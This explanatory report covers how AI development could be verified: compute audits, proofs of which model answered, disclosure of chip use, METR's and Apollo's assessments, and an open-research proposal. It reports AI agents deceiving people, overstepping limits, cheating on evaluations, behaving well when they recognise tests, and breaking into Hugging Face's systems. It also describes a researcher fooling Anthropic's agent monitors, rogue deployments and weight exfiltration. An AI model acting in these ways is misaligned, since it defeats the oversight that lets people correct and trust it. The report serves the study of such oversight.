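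Some of this needs no new technology. Scher and Thiergart say inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras if governments let them in. Chips already sold are harder to account for. Shavit warned in 2023 that governments might be unable to find many of the hundreds of thousands then in use. A baseline declaration of existing chips would therefore rely on owners' honesty and on what governments could learn about undeclared chips from sales records, electricity data and intelligence.

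MIRI's draft plan would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. At full speed, 16 H100s would take about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, where the ban begins, but only about a week to reach 10^22, where a run must be reported. The plan therefore still depends partly on people choosing to report the smallest reportable runs.

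A large hidden project also needs staff who stay silent. According to Baker and colleagues, OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google named 1,254 to its Gemini models. Those lists probably omit many of the people who built and ran the data centres. A secret project could employ fewer people and choose them carefully, and it may need fewer still as AI takes over more of the work.

Few of the technical methods are ready. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that the vast majority needed years of research and development. In 2025, Baker and colleagues' list of open problems still included detecting false training records, using sensors to estimate chips' work, and building trusted clusters.

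### FlashProve: proof of which model answered

Re-execution requires the developer to bring its secrets into a room shared with an inspector. Cryptography might make this unnecessary. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a computation produced a given result without revealing the confidential inputs. In 2023, Shavit thought such methods were too inefficient for large training runs. They have since become much faster for inference, the work a model does when it answers a request. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that these proofs used to be many orders of magnitude slower than the inference itself, and that two years of work has been closing the gap.

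On 2 November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that proves which model gave a particular answer. The provider first computes a commitment to the model's weights, once per model. This takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. After answering a request, the provider can generate a proof of about 19 megabytes. The customer checks it against the commitment in about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor, without seeing the weights.

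Producing the proof takes the most computation. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that it took roughly 70 to 95 times the usual GPU time (GPUs, or graphics processors, are the most common AI chips). Few providers would use that much for every answer, but an inspector could request proofs for a random sample, chosen after the provider had given the answers. If she sampled one answer in a thousand, the extra GPU time would be about 7% to 9.5% of the normal amount.

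This saving also depends on an early declaration. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses* explains that developers would have to publish a fingerprint of every model they release. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) adapts the method for commercial services and also requires the weights to be fixed at publication, before anyone challenges the provider to prove an answer. A provider that later switched to a cheaper model could not produce a valid proof for its answers.

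But the proof shows only which model answered, not how the developer trained it. A developer could train a model on forbidden data, or with ten times the permitted computation, and still produce valid proofs of its answers. FlashProve would be most useful to an inspector who had already tested a model and wanted to confirm that the public was using the same one.

The system has limits even for that purpose. Anthropic tested it on a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick that calculates in whole numbers, but providers normally use floating-point arithmetic, which involves rounding. Ticong reports that none of 192 stored answers from ordinary software matched the whole-number model's top choice at every word or word fragment. A provider would have to change how it runs its models or offer a looser check. Help Net Security adds that Anthropic does not promise that its paper, formally verified protocol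 and working code agree. UA.News reports that neither Anthropic nor any other developer currently plans to deploy the system.

*Sable* (2026), from a second team, presents another system for proving a model's answers. Adjusted for model size, its proofs for simpler models take about as long as FlashProve's, which suggests that the proving time is not specific to Anthropic's design. Each proof also reveals a little about the model's weights, and about 20,000 proofs would expose the weights of a closed model. For now, Sable therefore suits only models whose weights are already public.

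Proofs about training are at an earlier stage. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes itself as a proof of training, but it certifies how a committed checkpoint performs on an evaluation that an auditor chooses. This would help check claims about the model's abilities, but not about its data. At the AViD workshop, groups from the University of Birmingham and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab discussed proofs of how much computation a training run had used, which is the figure MIRI's thresholds depend on.

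## Publishing how a company's computing power is used

A developer could declare every big training run accurately and still leave out most of its research computing. Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, compared OpenAI with the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax and found that final training runs took a small share of each company's spending on research computing. Companies at the frontier also spend heavily on experiments to learn which ideas work.

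*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies account for all their computing power. Under the plan of 17 November, a company would log every job on its chips, sort the jobs into categories and publish each category's share of the total, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the result. The log would serve as the company's declaration, which the published shares would summarize.

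Dean and Larsen want these disclosures so that a company can slow down and prove to its rivals that it has. The company would move computing power from making its models more capable to serving customers and doing safety research. Dean and Larsen's two example disclosures show this change.

| Use of computing power | No slowdown | With slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
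| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, where the results also feed into training | 2% | 1% |
| Safeguards that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

These figures are illustrative, not from a real company. Capabilities research here means any research that makes models noticeably more capable, even if it also makes them safer. Dean and Larsen add the third row to the first because answers used in training also help improve the models. Counted this way, the capabilities total falls from 66% to 20%.

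### One experiment, from log to audit

Suppose a company has chips equivalent to 100,000 Nvidia H100s, which gives it 33.6 million H100-hours every two weeks. One of its researchers wants to know whether deleting near-duplicate web pages from the training data makes a model better at mathematics. She trains some small models on 1,000 newer chips for a day, using 24,000 GPU-hours.

The log entry gives her name, the type of chip, the start and end times, the code and the datasets. It also links to any jobs or AI agents that the experiment started, and to the agent that launched it, if there was one. Entries for customers' requests contain different details, such as the account, the model and the amount of text. They include the text itself unless the customer's contract forbids the company from keeping it.

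The company then converts the hours into a common unit. If it counts each newer chip as 2.5 H100s, the experiment comes to 60,000 H100-hours, or 0.18% of the two-week total. An AI classifier and human reviewers decide what kind of work the experiment was. Dean and Larsen's list of capabilities research includes experiments to improve data, so the 60,000 H100-hours count toward the 21.5 million that make up the 64%.

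The disclosure gives readers the 64%, the conversion ratios, a description of the method, an estimated error rate and a list of discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. It reveals nothing about this experiment, and readers can't use it to check the 64% themselves. Published claims about AI are often hard to check. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers and could directly verify only 21% of them from what the developers had released.

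An auditor with the log can check much more. She can compare the experiment's start and end times with the data centre's own records of which chips were busy. She can read the code to see whether it really removes web pages, and follow the links to see whether the experiment started other jobs that the company put in a different category.

### Totals and samples

The log also simplifies compute accounting, because the logged jobs and the idle time should add up to 33.6 million hours. If the company left the experiment out of the log, it would have to explain the missing 60,000 hours, most easily by calling them idle. Idle time at 7% is about 2.4 million hours, enough to hide 39 experiments of that size. The auditor therefore needs separate evidence, such as power records, that the chips were idle during those hours.

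At a real company, the idle share could be a very large amount of computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts OpenAI's computing power in 2025 at the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s. Seven per cent of that is 119,000, more than the 103,000 that Epoch estimates for all of OpenAI in 2023.

Because the log records hours, the auditor doesn't have to estimate utilisation. But the same share of hours can stand for different amounts of work. Epoch notes that research may involve fewer operations than a final training run that costs the same, because it tends to use chips less efficiently. If a company improved its research software, it could do more capabilities research without changing its published share.

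The reported shares also depend on the ratio a company uses to convert between chips. A company might have 50,000 H100s and 50,000 newer chips, and do all its capabilities research on the newer ones. That research takes 67% of its computing power if each newer chip counts as two H100s, and 75% if each counts as three. Either ratio could be right, because a new chip may be twice as fast at one task and three times as fast at another. Publishing the ratios at least lets outsiders see which one the company chose.

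Companies may also disagree about which chips to count. Cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft run some developers' models for their own customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* calls it debatable whether this capacity belongs to the developer, which may be unable to switch it to research. Anthropic pays for such capacity, whereas OpenAI did not before 2026. If one of two otherwise identical companies counts this capacity and the other leaves it out, the second will appear to devote a larger share of its computing to research.

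Dean and Larsen add a public check on work that a company says is not capabilities research. Each disclosure would describe perhaps 30 such projects, chosen at random, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If this work takes 4% of all computing, and a quarter of it is really capabilities research, the chance that at least one of the 30 descriptions covers a mislabelled project is 1 − 0.75^30, or more than 99.9%. But readers also have to recognise the project as capabilities research. If they would do so only one time in ten, the chance of detection falls to 53%. If the company writes the descriptions itself, readers depend on the auditor to compare them with the code.

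### What counts as capabilities research

An auditor who can read the code may still not know how to classify a project. Suppose a team studies why a model gives false answers and finds a fix that makes it both safer and more useful. Dean and Larsen would count that as capabilities research, but they admit that the term is hard to define precisely and that there are many edge cases. They think the exact line matters little as long as a company can't make its models much more capable through work that the definition excludes.

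Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition of capabilities research that still works when companies relabel their projects to get around it, and that experts can apply consistently even when they disagree about how useful a project is. They reject counting everything an AI company does as capabilities research, which would meet both criteria, because a company under a limit would then have no protected room for safety research or for serving customers. Still, they would rather count a harmless project as capabilities research than miss one that speeds up progress.

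If a company has to count borderline safety projects towards its computing limit, it may drop them because they compete with training for the same computing power. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) call for counting rules that leave little room for gaming and don't discourage companies from reducing risk. It may be impossible to achieve both for borderline projects.

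Anthropic had published some figures of its own two months before Dean and Larsen's proposal. According to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026), 6% of the computing power that the company used for AI research in one week of July went to safety. The share for other research in Dean and Larsen's first example is also about 6% (4 of the 68 percentage points that go to research), but the two figures measure different things. Anthropic's covers fields such as alignment (getting models to act as people intend) and interpretability (finding out how they work inside), and some of that work may also improve its models. If half of it did, Anthropic's figure would fall to 3% under Dean and Larsen's rule.

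Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also describes a plan for independent evaluators from several organisations to monitor figures like these from inside the company. They could test whether Anthropic applies its definition consistently, but they would need a definition that both companies accept to compare Anthropic with another developer.

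### An error of about 6%

Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong reason to cheat. A company that publishes how it divides its computing power only for information gains little by moving a project from one category to another, but under a limit the same move could free thousands of chips for training.

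They argue that additional measures could hold the error to about 6% even under that pressure. The figure is their estimate of how well a more thorough audit would withstand attempts to evade it, not the result of a trial at a company. In a post the next day, Larsen and Dean (2026) wrote that they were "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal and had published quickly because they thought the matter urgent.

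If the 6% means six percentage points of all the company's computing power, its importance depends on the limit. Larsen and Dean discuss capping capabilities research at 15%. They roughly estimate that this would delay an "intelligence explosion" (a rapid acceleration as AI takes over AI research) by a year. A company that reported 15% might actually be using 21%, two fifths more than the cap allows. The audit would easily expose a company still at 66%, but it could miss one that had made most of the required cut and continued some extra research.

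Dean and Larsen worry most about two distortions, the misclassification of capabilities research and the use of computing power outside the company. Both can happen without any intent to deceive, for instance if staff tend to choose the more convenient label. Dean and Larsen recommend that the company state explicitly in each disclosure that it is doing neither. An auditor who later found a clear case could then show that the statement was false without having to prove intent.

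In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) separates the audit into two tasks: confirming how the company uses the chips that auditors can see, and making sure it isn't using any others. A perfect log is enough only for the first task. The second depends on chip inventories and the search for hidden data centres. Lifland argues that nearly every plan to slow AI development needs both, even one that only requires safeguards, because a company could switch off the safeguards on unmonitored chips.

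The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, would encourage companies to move resources away from automated AI research only if that research passed a threshold for serious risk. Such a rule would still need a log, which would have to separate the risky kinds of automated research from the rest, a finer distinction than Dean and Larsen's.

### Books kept all year

Companies already keep financial records similarly. They enter sales and payments as they happen, and at the end of the year an auditor tests a sample, checks that the ledger adds up to the published accounts, and asks banks to confirm the balances. Auditors often sample larger sums with higher probability, as Dean and Larsen do with projects. If the company had kept no books, someone would first have to reconstruct the year from receipts and bank statements. Reconstructing past use of computing power might be impossible,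 because chips keep little trace of old jobs.

A compute audit would have weaker outside evidence than a financial audit. A bank keeps its own record of how much money a company has. Chip suppliers and electricity companies could likewise confirm how many chips a developer bought and how much power it used, but they don't know what any experiment was for.

Financial auditors sometimes miss false classifications too. In 2002 the American telephone company WorldCom admitted that it had recorded $3.8 billion of ordinary running costs as investment, which made it look far more profitable than it was. It had really spent the money, so checking its total spending would not have exposed the fraud. WorldCom's internal auditors found it after the outside auditor had missed it. Dean and Larsen hope for similar vigilance inside AI companies, where chief executives and boards would want to be sure they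 weren't signing a false disclosure. They suggest putting the disclosure first in the safety framework that companies publish under California's SB 53, then in financial filings or another channel with real liability.

A rough calculation suggests that the sampling would be cheap. Thirty projects every two weeks is 780 a year, which would keep about seven auditors busy full time if each project took one auditor two days. Companies already record much of their customers' use to bill for it, so most of the new logging would cover their own research. The calculation leaves out the search for hidden chips and the extra measures behind the 6% estimate, which could cost much more than the sampling.

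The auditor would also need access that companies have been reluctant to give. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that outside evaluators often have few resources and a limited view of how developers build their models. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised some evaluators the same access as employees. But Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not fully kept this promise, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. A compute auditor would ask for some of their most valuable intellectual property, since the code and data of unpublished experiments show what a company plans to do next.

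*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft from June 2026, describes a stricter system for governments that don't trust each other. It relies little on totals such as the split between training and inference, because they reveal too little about whether individual jobs obey the rules. Instead, devices on the data centre's network would hash the traffic, and the inspector could have a random sample tested later, much as in Shavit's plan for training runs. In Dean and Larsen's basic plan the company writes the log itself, so separate devices would give the auditor a second record to compare with the log. The draft suggests that this equipment should cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For $10 billion worth of chips, those limits are $1 billion and $100 million.

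### When the share falls but the work grows

A company can cut the share of its computing power that goes to capabilities research and still do more of that research. Epoch estimates that OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in 2024 and again in 2025. If a company cut the capabilities share from 66% to 20% while its computing power quadrupled, it would have about a fifth more computing power for capabilities research than before. A cap on the share therefore slows a fast-growing company much less than it appears to, so outsiders also need to know the company's total computing power.

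They would also need to know how much the company gets out of each chip. An employee of METR, which tests AI models, made this point in a personal capacity after OpenAI proposed a different measure in November. The employee argued that AI research is speeding up largely because developers achieve more with the same computing power, which a count of chips would not measure.

OpenAI's measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A lower score is better. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the measure but points out that it covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, and that scores from different companies are hard to compare. OpenAI's models barely improved by this measure in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, because nearly all the progress came from later stages of training.

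## What developers can declare about capabilities: METR's 2026 assessments

An inspector can't tell from figures for computing power whether a model can break into a bank's computers or hide its actions from the people running it. In May 2026 METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published its first Frontier Risk Report, which examined such dangers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. METR tested the companies' most capable internal models itself, but it relied heavily on the companies' answers to a questionnaire to learn how they built and used those models.

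### Questions that needed a reason

METR announced in its *November 2025 progress report* that it would assess each company as a whole at regular intervals, instead of one model at a time. One of the organisers later described the process on the blog Planned Obsolescence. METR first had to decide what argument about risk it wanted to make, and then write questions to gather the information that argument needed. Each question needed an obvious connection to misalignment, the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions. METR's contacts at the companies passed the answers to more senior staff, lawyers and communications staff reviewed them, and METR then received an official response. The companies could redact any of this information from the published report. For months, only a small group at METR could see all the material and discuss it.

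The report's main concern was a "rogue deployment", a group of AI agents (models that carry out tasks by operating software) running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded, as summarised in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from a company that was actively investigating, or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

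Some of the companies' answers supported these conclusions well. METR asked whether any model could think in "neuralese", long chains of internal calculation that produce no readable text, and all four companies said their models were not built that way. METR also tested models on four sets of problems without letting them write out their reasoning. It concluded that the most advanced models needed written reasoning for hard tasks, so monitoring what they wrote would probably work.

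The companies also stated that they had not intentionally trained their models to make this reasoning look legible. This matters because a model trained to write acceptable reasoning might learn to leave out the parts that would alarm a reader. To check the statement, METR would have needed the training data and the rules for rewarding the model. Even a sincere statement would not have ruled out accidental training on the models' reasoning, which several companies have reported.

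METR could ask a company only about dangers it had already identified. It could not ask for a detailed description of the training process, which might have pointed to a danger nobody at METR had thought of. A friend of the organiser compared this to auditing a building's security by asking the staff whether they know of any unlocked doors, without seeing the blueprints. New considerations emerged once METR could talk to more people, but by then the redactions were finished.

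One METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents for severe misbehaviour, and had to keep the work secret even from his own manager. Acting in place of a model, he disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. They would have caught him almost immediately if they had also covered his notes and brainstorming, so METR thinks current models would find it very hard to do the same. If Anthropic didn't know about these weaknesses, it could not have declared them in a questionnaire.

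The organiser works for METR and would prefer total research transparency, where rivals could see all AI research. The companies might therefore describe the same months differently.

### Two versions of Anthropic's risk report

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR used internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, with about fifteen interviews. That is nearly 140 person-days, more than four times Kelley's estimate for the field investigation of South Africa's weapons claim.

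METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Its calculation from Anthropic's index of test results gave 1.9, or 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. This uncertainty remained even though METR had the data. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

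Access did change the estimate, however. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had estimated the acceleration at 1.7 in the technical document for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher because it included newer models Anthropic had not yet released.

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

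The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to two. METR judged that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

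METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to say that material had been redacted and which findings depended on it, so readers can see roughly where evidence is missing, but they can't check the conclusions against it.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, accepted that drawback. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining exactly what drove the acceleration would reveal commercial secrets and help other developers go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that malicious actors could use some of the information relevant to safety.

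These are good reasons not to publish the evidence, but they apply less to an evaluator who has promised to keep it secret, and Anthropic showed METR much of it. Evaluators can also leak information, though, and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks of its models' architecture (the design of their internal calculations) because evaluators may also work for other companies.

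### Three scores for one model

A developer finds out what its model can do only by testing it, and the result depends on elicitation, the effort put into getting the model to show the most it can do. Test results can therefore vary with the tester, unlike a measurement of a missile's length, because the tester chooses the model's instructions, tools, time and number of attempts.

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of completing each of 100 hacking tasks on any given attempt. If the tester allows one attempt per task, the model should score about 10%. If the tester allows 20 independent attempts and counts a task as done when any of them works, the expected score is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. Both scores are accurate, but the higher one is a better guide to what a patient criminal could do with the model, provided he can tell which attempt worked.

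The software around the model also affects what the model can do. If the software doesn't save the results of earlier steps, for example, the model may fail a long task that it could otherwise finish.

The tester also has to decide how to score cheating. Models sometimes exploit a flaw in a test to pass without doing the task. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at tasks of a certain length, succeeds honestly in eight, cheats successfully in six and fails in six. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the tester excludes those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success.

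METR found that agents had hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated on some of the long tasks they seemed to have completed. If a rule required extra safeguards for any model with a success rate above 50%, the developer in the example could truthfully declare a figure above or below 50%.

A useful declaration of capabilities would therefore include the whole test set-up, a record of every attempt, and scoring rules fixed before the test. An inspector could then repeat a sample of the tests, as with a training run, and confirm that the declared score was correct. Repeating them would not show that the score was the highest the model could reach, or that the developer had tested every skill that mattered. Nobody can list everything a model can do, so the declaration can't be complete in the way a list of missiles can.

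An inspector looking for a higher score needs time to try other methods. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model in five business days before its release but got four. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) compares this with a voluntary standard under which an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. If a developer declared its own best set-up, the evaluators could spend those four days trying to improve on it instead of rediscovering it.

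### When the model recognises the test

A model may behave differently if it can tell that somebody is testing it. Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction *r* of ordinary tasks, recognises a fraction *a* of tests, and always behaves well in the ones it recognises. If the tests otherwise resemble ordinary tasks, the chance of seeing it misbehave at least once in *n* tests is

1 − (1 − *r*(1 − *a*))^*n*.

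If *r* is 5% and the model recognises no tests, 59 tests give the inspector a 95% chance of seeing the misbehaviour. If it recognises 90% of them, her chance falls to 26%, and she would need 598 tests to bring it back to 95%. If it recognises all of them, no number of tests is enough. She usually doesn't know *a*, so she can't tell how strong the evidence from a clean result is. A model can also distort a test of ability by deliberately doing badly when it recognises the test.

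*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, refers to joint work with OpenAI showing that awareness of evaluation and oversight affects how models behave. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models when the models think nobody is watching or controlling them.

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, told NPR that he sees fairly strong evidence that current models aren't gaming their tasks to serve a long-term goal. METR similarly knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. But it found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to finish it.

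Records of real use are less vulnerable to this problem, since the model is doing an actual job. METR's report drew on incidents that companies had described to it privately, but an evaluator also needs to know whether a company has left any out. There can be many incidents. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that 80 incidents showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

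### Earlier versions, data and rewards

An inspector who receives only a finished model can test how it behaves but can't see how its behaviour changed during training. In an invented example, she finds no sabotage in the finished model, but its reasoning mentions the possibility of a test in most tasks. She then tests two versions saved during training. The earlier version sabotaged 8% of its tasks and rarely mentioned a possible test, while the later one sabotaged 3% and mentioned it often. Training may have removed the sabotage, or the model may have learned to avoid it when it suspects a test.

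An evaluator can use the training data to decide how much weight to give a clean result. If the developer trained the model on scenarios that closely resembled her test, she can learn little from a clean result about other situations, so she should write new tests that look different. A clean result should reassure her more if the data contained nothing similar.

Inspectors can also use a model's training rewards to decide what to test. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a grader, often another program, rewards good results. If the grader accepts a program that only appears to work, training rewards the model for cheating. An inspector who can read the grader's rules can look for such mistakes and then test whether the model cheats in similar situations elsewhere. Apollo and OpenAI found that, as reinforcement learning goes on, models can increasingly favour what the grader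 rewards over the user's instructions. Researchers can see such a trend only if they can test several versions of a model.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version also comes too late. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo says the problem arose much earlier in development, so a test of the finished model could not have caught it. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* notes that the company has given outside evaluators early versions of its models since GPT-4. But without the training data and rewards, evaluators can only guess why an early version differs from the final one.

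Apollo's assessment at OpenAI, which the two organisations announced on 16 November 2026, comes closer to checking a declaration. It will examine four specific claims about OpenAI's models, which *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out. "Subversion" here means working covertly against the developer's intentions. The second column gives the records that seem most useful for testing each claim.

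| Claim | Most useful records |
|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | Training data, grading rules and changes made during training |
| Strong tests do not bring out subversion | Finished and earlier versions, with results of past tests |
| Models have not attempted subversion in internal use | Monitoring records and flagged behaviour |
| Monitors would detect the reasoning behind subversion | The monitoring systems, and examples of models' reasoning |

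Access to these records doesn't prove that the tested model is the one the public uses, which needs a separate check such as FlashProve.

### Evaluators at the next desk

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to bring outside evaluators into the company. The evaluators would get desks, access badges and information about training and safety procedures, and could publish their key findings without editorial control by Anthropic, Ough (2026) reports in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?*. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged to do the same.

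Six METR employees had started work at Anthropic by 15 October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* gives the terms at Anthropic, and Mowshowitz quotes the terms at OpenAI.

| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams can see, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly |
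| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material for reviewing one chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, earlier versions, training data and monitoring records, for six people over four months | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Training runs, for a study of models' internal workings | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

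METR's team at Anthropic no longer has to justify every question in advance, and Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues. This should make it easier to find dangers that nobody thought to ask about. OpenAI gives a similar reason for its own programme, saying access lets assessors find failures the company may not have anticipated.

Two restrictions from the questionnaire remain, however. METR's team at Anthropic works apart from its colleagues, and even METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's material. Model architecture is also excluded, which affects a question that was important to the Frontier Risk Report: whether models can do long chains of reasoning without writing them down. METR's confidence in monitoring written reasoning depended partly on knowing that they could not. Anthropic says it will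 generally try to share architectural details when the stakes justify it, after internal approval, so the team may still get an answer to a specific question.

Apollo faces a different restriction, which is that it can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless the company formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. When OpenAI does attest, it makes the employee's remark a company statement that later evidence could prove false.

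The companies also choose their evaluators, and some evaluators depend on the companies. Stanciuc reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, although Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also has a separate arrangement to promote Anthropic's products to companies. METR takes no payment for its assessments but has acknowledged that free use of companies' models gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) notes that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

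Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's programme and its choice of evaluators, but argues that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge because none of the evaluators gets the general access an employee has. METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers the company's largest reinforcement learning run. METR can examine versions of the model from that run, records of what the model did in training and tests, and the misbehaviour that monitors flagged. It can set its own priorities within the run, but under the agreement this first assessment doesn't cover OpenAI's other training.

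## Plan A: letting rivals see all AI research

The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI can see much of what the companies' staff see, but they must keep most of it confidential. On 9 July 2026 the AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit, proposed opening nearly all such material to everyone, including rivals in China. Its *AI 2040* is a year-by-year scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040 under an agreement called Plan A. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the group. His co-authors include Larsen, Dean and Lifland, who later wrote about auditing companies' use of computing power.

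Axios' *First look* (2026) lists Plan A's main measures as slowing research, forcing AI companies to be more transparent, and spreading power across more companies and countries. The AI Futures Project calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction. Nobody has tried it, so its supporters can argue that it would make inspection cheaper but have no data to show it.

The agreement starts with a baseline declaration of chips. According to *Introducing Plan A*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the plan, the two governments would control where new chips go and trace the existing ones. They would then move nearly all of them into data centres that the other side may audit. Each government would keep regulating its own companies.

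### What opens and what stays closed

Some of these data centres would only run approved models for customers. The others would do research and training under "total research transparency". *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes this rule, roughly, as letting everyone see anything an AI researcher can see and run any experiment a researcher can run.

| Material | Who can see it |
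|---|---|
| Code, model designs, prompts, models' written reasoning, results of experiments | Anyone who asks, through a public database |
| Model weights, the numbers a model computes as it runs, some training data and some training settings | No person, inside the company or outside it |
| Customers' conversations | Separate privacy rules apply |

Suppose a professor in Brazil suspects that a company's training rewards cheating. She could buy computing time inside the research data centre, test a version of the model saved halfway through training, and ask an AI to search the logs for similar cases. She would get her results but would not receive the model's weights. A copy of whatever she took out would go into the public database, so her competitors could read it too.

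Everything that leaves would pass through a channel limited to about one megabyte per second, which is meant to stop anyone from smuggling out the weights. Users would bid for space on the channel. How long a theft would take depends on the size of the model and how much of the channel the thief controls. Alexander writes that it would take decades, but one terabyte of weights would take less than twelve days at full speed, or a little over three years at 1% of it. The thief would also have to disguise the weights as ordinary results, because the public would get a copy of everything sent out.

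### Why checking might become cheap

With open research, outsiders could investigate a clue without first justifying their questions, as METR had to do with its questionnaire. They could also discuss their findings with anyone from the first day.

Governments could also write less precise rules. Many AI companies have said they intend not to put "too much training pressure" on their models' written reasoning. An auditor with a checklist would need a definition of "too much". If researchers at rival companies could read the training code, they could object to a doubtful case as soon as it appeared, even if the rule's writers had not foreseen it.

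A cheat would also find it hard to predict what a worldwide public might look for in the logs. The AI Futures Project thinks it would probably be much easier to outwit a small group of overworked government auditors. Openness might also remove some reasons to cheat. For example, a company might want to develop a model that reasons without readable text to gain an advantage over its rivals. If rivals could copy the method at once, the company would gain less from making its model harder to monitor.

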